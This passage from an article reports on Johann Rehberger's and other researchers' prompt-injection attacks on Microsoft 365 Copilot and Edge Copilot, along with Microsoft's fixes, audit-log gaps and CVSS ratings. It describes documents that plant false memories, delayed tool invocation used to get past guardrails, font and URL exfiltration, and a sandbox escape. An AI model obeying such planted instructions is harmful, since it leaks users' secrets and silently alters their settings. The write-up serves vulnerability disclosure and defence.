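Rehberger advises other companies about what he calls AI widgets, assistants designed to be embedded in other websites. If a widget relies on a CSP to prevent leaks, the host site's operator has to know that and set the policy accordingly. Microsoft ran both the assistant and the host sites, and its CSPs still differed.

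### Planting and deleting memories

Microsoft announced memory for Microsoft 365 Copilot on July 14, 2025. alliparrett (2025), a Microsoft employee, wrote that Copilot would pick up details such as "I prefer Python for data science" and use them in later conversations. The feature was on by default. According to Microsoft, Copilot saved information only when there was "a clear intent to remember".

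Rehberger showed that a document could supply that intent. His test document contained instructions for Copilot to record that the user was 102 years old, lived in "the Matrix" in Washington state and preferred answers in Mandarin Chinese. Copilot saved all of it and afterwards answered English questions in Mandarin. The only sign of the change was a small "Memory updated" note below the user's message.

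A document could also make Copilot delete memories. An attacker might use this to remove evidence or wipe out the user's saved preferences.

To make the attack more reliable, Rehberger used delayed tool invocation, in which the injected instructions tell Copilot to wait for a later user message, such as "yes", before using a tool. Some assistants run a sensitive tool only when the user's own message seems to call for it, but a document can get the user to send such a message. Attackers often have the assistant repeat the planted instructions as well, which makes it more likely to follow them when the user replies. Rehberger says that in Copilot's case the delay mainly helped him get past guardrails, the measures that discourage a model from following harmful instructions.

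His document for this test was another biography of Albert Einstein, with an instruction in the middle. When the user uploaded it and asked for a summary, Copilot gave an ordinary one and ended by asking whether the information had been helpful. The instruction covered both "yes" and "no", so either reply made Copilot write to its memory. The user had no reason to think that answering would give permission for anything.

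### A stored instruction that leaks later secrets

On November 19, Rehberger sent Microsoft a demonstration that combined the memory attack with the preview leak. The Einstein document now made Copilot falsely remember that the user wanted any password or code shown immediately in an HTML preview. The false preference also included loading a font from Rehberger's server, with the password or code in the font's URL.

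After that, the attack no longer needed the document. When the user mentioned a secret in a new conversation, Copilot recalled the preference, wrote the page and opened the preview, and the browser sent the secret to Rehberger. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated a memory attack in a mock application in 2023, but Rehberger's worked in a commercial product and also sent data out. He calls this type of attack SpAIware.

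The Word attack took what Copilot could find at the time. The stored instruction could also catch secrets created after the attacker wrote the document, but only if the user brought them into a chat, a limit the Word attack did not have.

According to Microsoft's documentation, deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it. Turning memory off stops Copilot from using saved memories but leaves them in place. A user who became suspicious and deleted the Einstein conversation would still have had the attacker's instruction, and would have had to find and delete it in the settings.

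### Missing audit logs

An organisation that suspected such an attack would want to know when Copilot's memory had changed. According to Microsoft's documentation, which Rehberger quotes as of April 13, 2026, memory actions "don't generate audit log entries in Purview", Microsoft's system for compliance and investigations. That sentence was still there on May 14. Rehberger considers the lack of audit entries indefensible for a feature that is on by default and lets untrusted text change how the assistant behaves.

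Administrators could turn memory off for everyone or for particular users, and they could search saved memories, which Microsoft keeps in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. But they could not restrict what Copilot saved, and searching would help only if they already had a reason to look.

Microsoft has since extended its retention policies, which set how long an organisation keeps its data, to Copilot's memory. The policies did not cover memory in May. On August 21, Microsoft announced in a roadmap entry, *RM569612* (2026), that administrators would be able to keep old versions of memories for investigations. The policies now preserve earlier versions of edited or deleted memories for a set period, as Asböck reported on October 4 in *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* (2026). Redmond described the same change later that month in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover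 for Interactions and Memory* (2026).

With such a policy, an investigator could recover an instruction that an attacker had planted and then deleted. The policy differs from an audit log, which would record each change as an event and could trigger an alert. It is unclear whether Microsoft has added audit entries since May.

### Consumer Copilot and Edge

The consumer Copilot had similar problems. An uploaded file could make it save false "durable facts", its name for long-term memories.

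Late in 2025, Microsoft also gave the Copilot in its Edge browser a tool for opening web pages. Rehberger planted instructions in a file and used the same delay. Once the user typed "yes", Copilot collected everything it remembered about the user, added it to a web address on Rehberger's server and opened that address. Opening the page was enough to send the data, so the attack didn't need an image or font this time.

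He is not sure that the consumer Copilot ever had both flaws at once. Microsoft may have fixed the memory flaw before it added the browsing tool. If so, nobody could have stored a lasting instruction to leak data in the consumer version, though this was possible in the workplace product.

When Rehberger retried the Edge attack a few weeks before his talk, Copilot blocked the file. Microsoft told him it had reproduced the attack some months earlier but no longer could. He thinks the most likely explanation is a combination of guardrails and input filters, which reworded instructions might still get past.

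Rehberger also recommends a defence that Google and OpenAI use. Their assistants check an address against the company's search index before automatically opening it or loading content from it. A newly made address containing someone's password will not be in a public index, so it fails the check. He notes attackers can still leak small amounts of data, and he does not believe Microsoft's Copilots have a similar check yet.

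### The fixes and their dates

Embrace The Red gives these dates for the workplace product. The CVE date comes from Microsoft's catalogue entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 16, 2025 | Rehberger reports the background image and font requests |
| November 12 | MSRC confirms that it can reproduce the leak |
| November 19 | Rehberger shares the combined memory and preview attack |
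| December 6 | Microsoft reports the combined attack as fixed |
| December 17 | Microsoft awards a bounty |
| February 25, 2026 | Microsoft is rolling out a fix for the preview leak |
| March 5 | Microsoft reports the preview leak as fixed |
| March 19 | Microsoft publishes CVE-2026-24299 |

The preview fix took 140 days, about as long as the 2024 fix.

Microsoft dealt with the memory attacks first. It reported in December that documents could no longer add or delete memories in the ways Rehberger had shown, and it fixed the consumer version on December 6. Rehberger assumes that Microsoft trained the model to resist such instructions and blocked some incoming malicious content. Microsoft classes both kinds of defence as probabilistic. For the next three months, an attacker could no longer use Rehberger's method to leave a lasting instruction, but the preview could still leak data in a single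 conversation.

### The medium severity score

CVE-2026-24299 has a CVSS score of 5.3 out of 10 (medium), which looks low for an attack that could steal a mailbox's contents. Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality as high and recorded that the attacker needed no account or privileges. It also recorded that the attack required user interaction and had high complexity, which lowered the score, but it gives no reason for either rating.

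Rehberger calls the attack zero-click because the victim only used Copilot normally. Under CVSS, an attack requires user interaction if anyone other than the attacker has to take part, as the victim did here, so both descriptions can be correct.

The disagreement also has a limited effect on the score. Under the CVSS formula, changing only the user interaction entry would raise the score to 5.9, which is still medium. Changing only the complexity from high to low would raise it to 6.5, and changing both would raise it to 7.5, which is high.

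A high complexity rating means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Microsoft could defend the rating by pointing to the host sites' varied policies and the unpredictability of language models. But Rehberger reports that the preview opened reliably and that the font request worked in many applications. His evidence therefore gives more reason to question the complexity rating than the user interaction rating.

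Microsoft also recorded no effect on integrity, meaning the attacker could not alter data. That rating fits the preview leak but not the planting of false memories, and the entry does not mention memory.

A flaw with a medium CVSS score can have a higher rating on MSRC's own scale. Varonis reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak, a one-click Copilot leak made public in June 2026, a maximum severity of critical, but Microsoft's CVSS score for it was 6.5, or medium, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). The National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, scored it 7.5 because its assessors judged that the attack required no user interaction, even though the victim had to click a link.

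### Whether Microsoft's blocks held

In July 2025, MSRC said it blocked known ways of sending data out and looked for variants of each reported flaw. Other researchers' findings from before and after that statement show that these measures left gaps.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, about half a year after the fix for Rehberger's link exploit. With this attack, an email could make Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. Copilot's filter missed a less common way of writing links and images. Information Security Buzz reports that Teams and SharePoint, which the CSP allowed, could pass the data to an attacker.

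Ravia (2025) presented EchoLeak as the first of its kind in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. By Rehberger's definition, the 2023 Bing Chat leak was already zero-click, because the data left while the victim was simply chatting. EchoLeak did reach much more valuable data. Willison described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

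SearchLeak began with a link to Microsoft's own site that contained instructions for Copilot. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned dangerous HTML into plain text, but it ran only after Copilot finished its answer. By then, the browser had already requested an image through Bing.

The most recent findings are in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which was published on December 3, 2026, and describes three zero-click attacks. They come from Cato AI Labs, whose team had found EchoLeak at Aim Security, before Cato Networks bought that company. The attacker's email worked without being opened, as long as the user later asked Copilot something that made it retrieve the email.

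*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes three attacks that each sent data out by a different route. One used an image that Bing fetched, and another used a link inside a file that Copilot had created, which Microsoft's background systems then opened. In the third, Copilot ran code that escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access. Microsoft rated this last flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 8.6, although the attack also required the victim to use Copilot.

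Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20, and Microsoft fixed them on September 17, November 11 and November 15. Microsoft told customers in its advisory that they did not need to do anything, since the fixes were on its servers. Cato knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the repeated leaks through Bing support it. In June, Varonis described a leak through Bing's image fetching that Microsoft had already fixed, and Cato reported another within about two months. The two leaks may have used different Bing features, but an image request to an allowed Microsoft server could still end up at an attacker's server.

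Like the HTML preview, the file and code routes depended on Copilot's ability to do more than write text. A CSP governs only what the user's browser loads, so it has no effect on a file that Microsoft's servers open or on code that runs in a sandbox.

It is harder to tell whether the memory fixes worked. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026 on CoSnitch, a Copilot leak found by Varonis that also relied on planting lasting memories. Microsoft has fixed it, but it is unclear whether the attack still worked after the December fixes.
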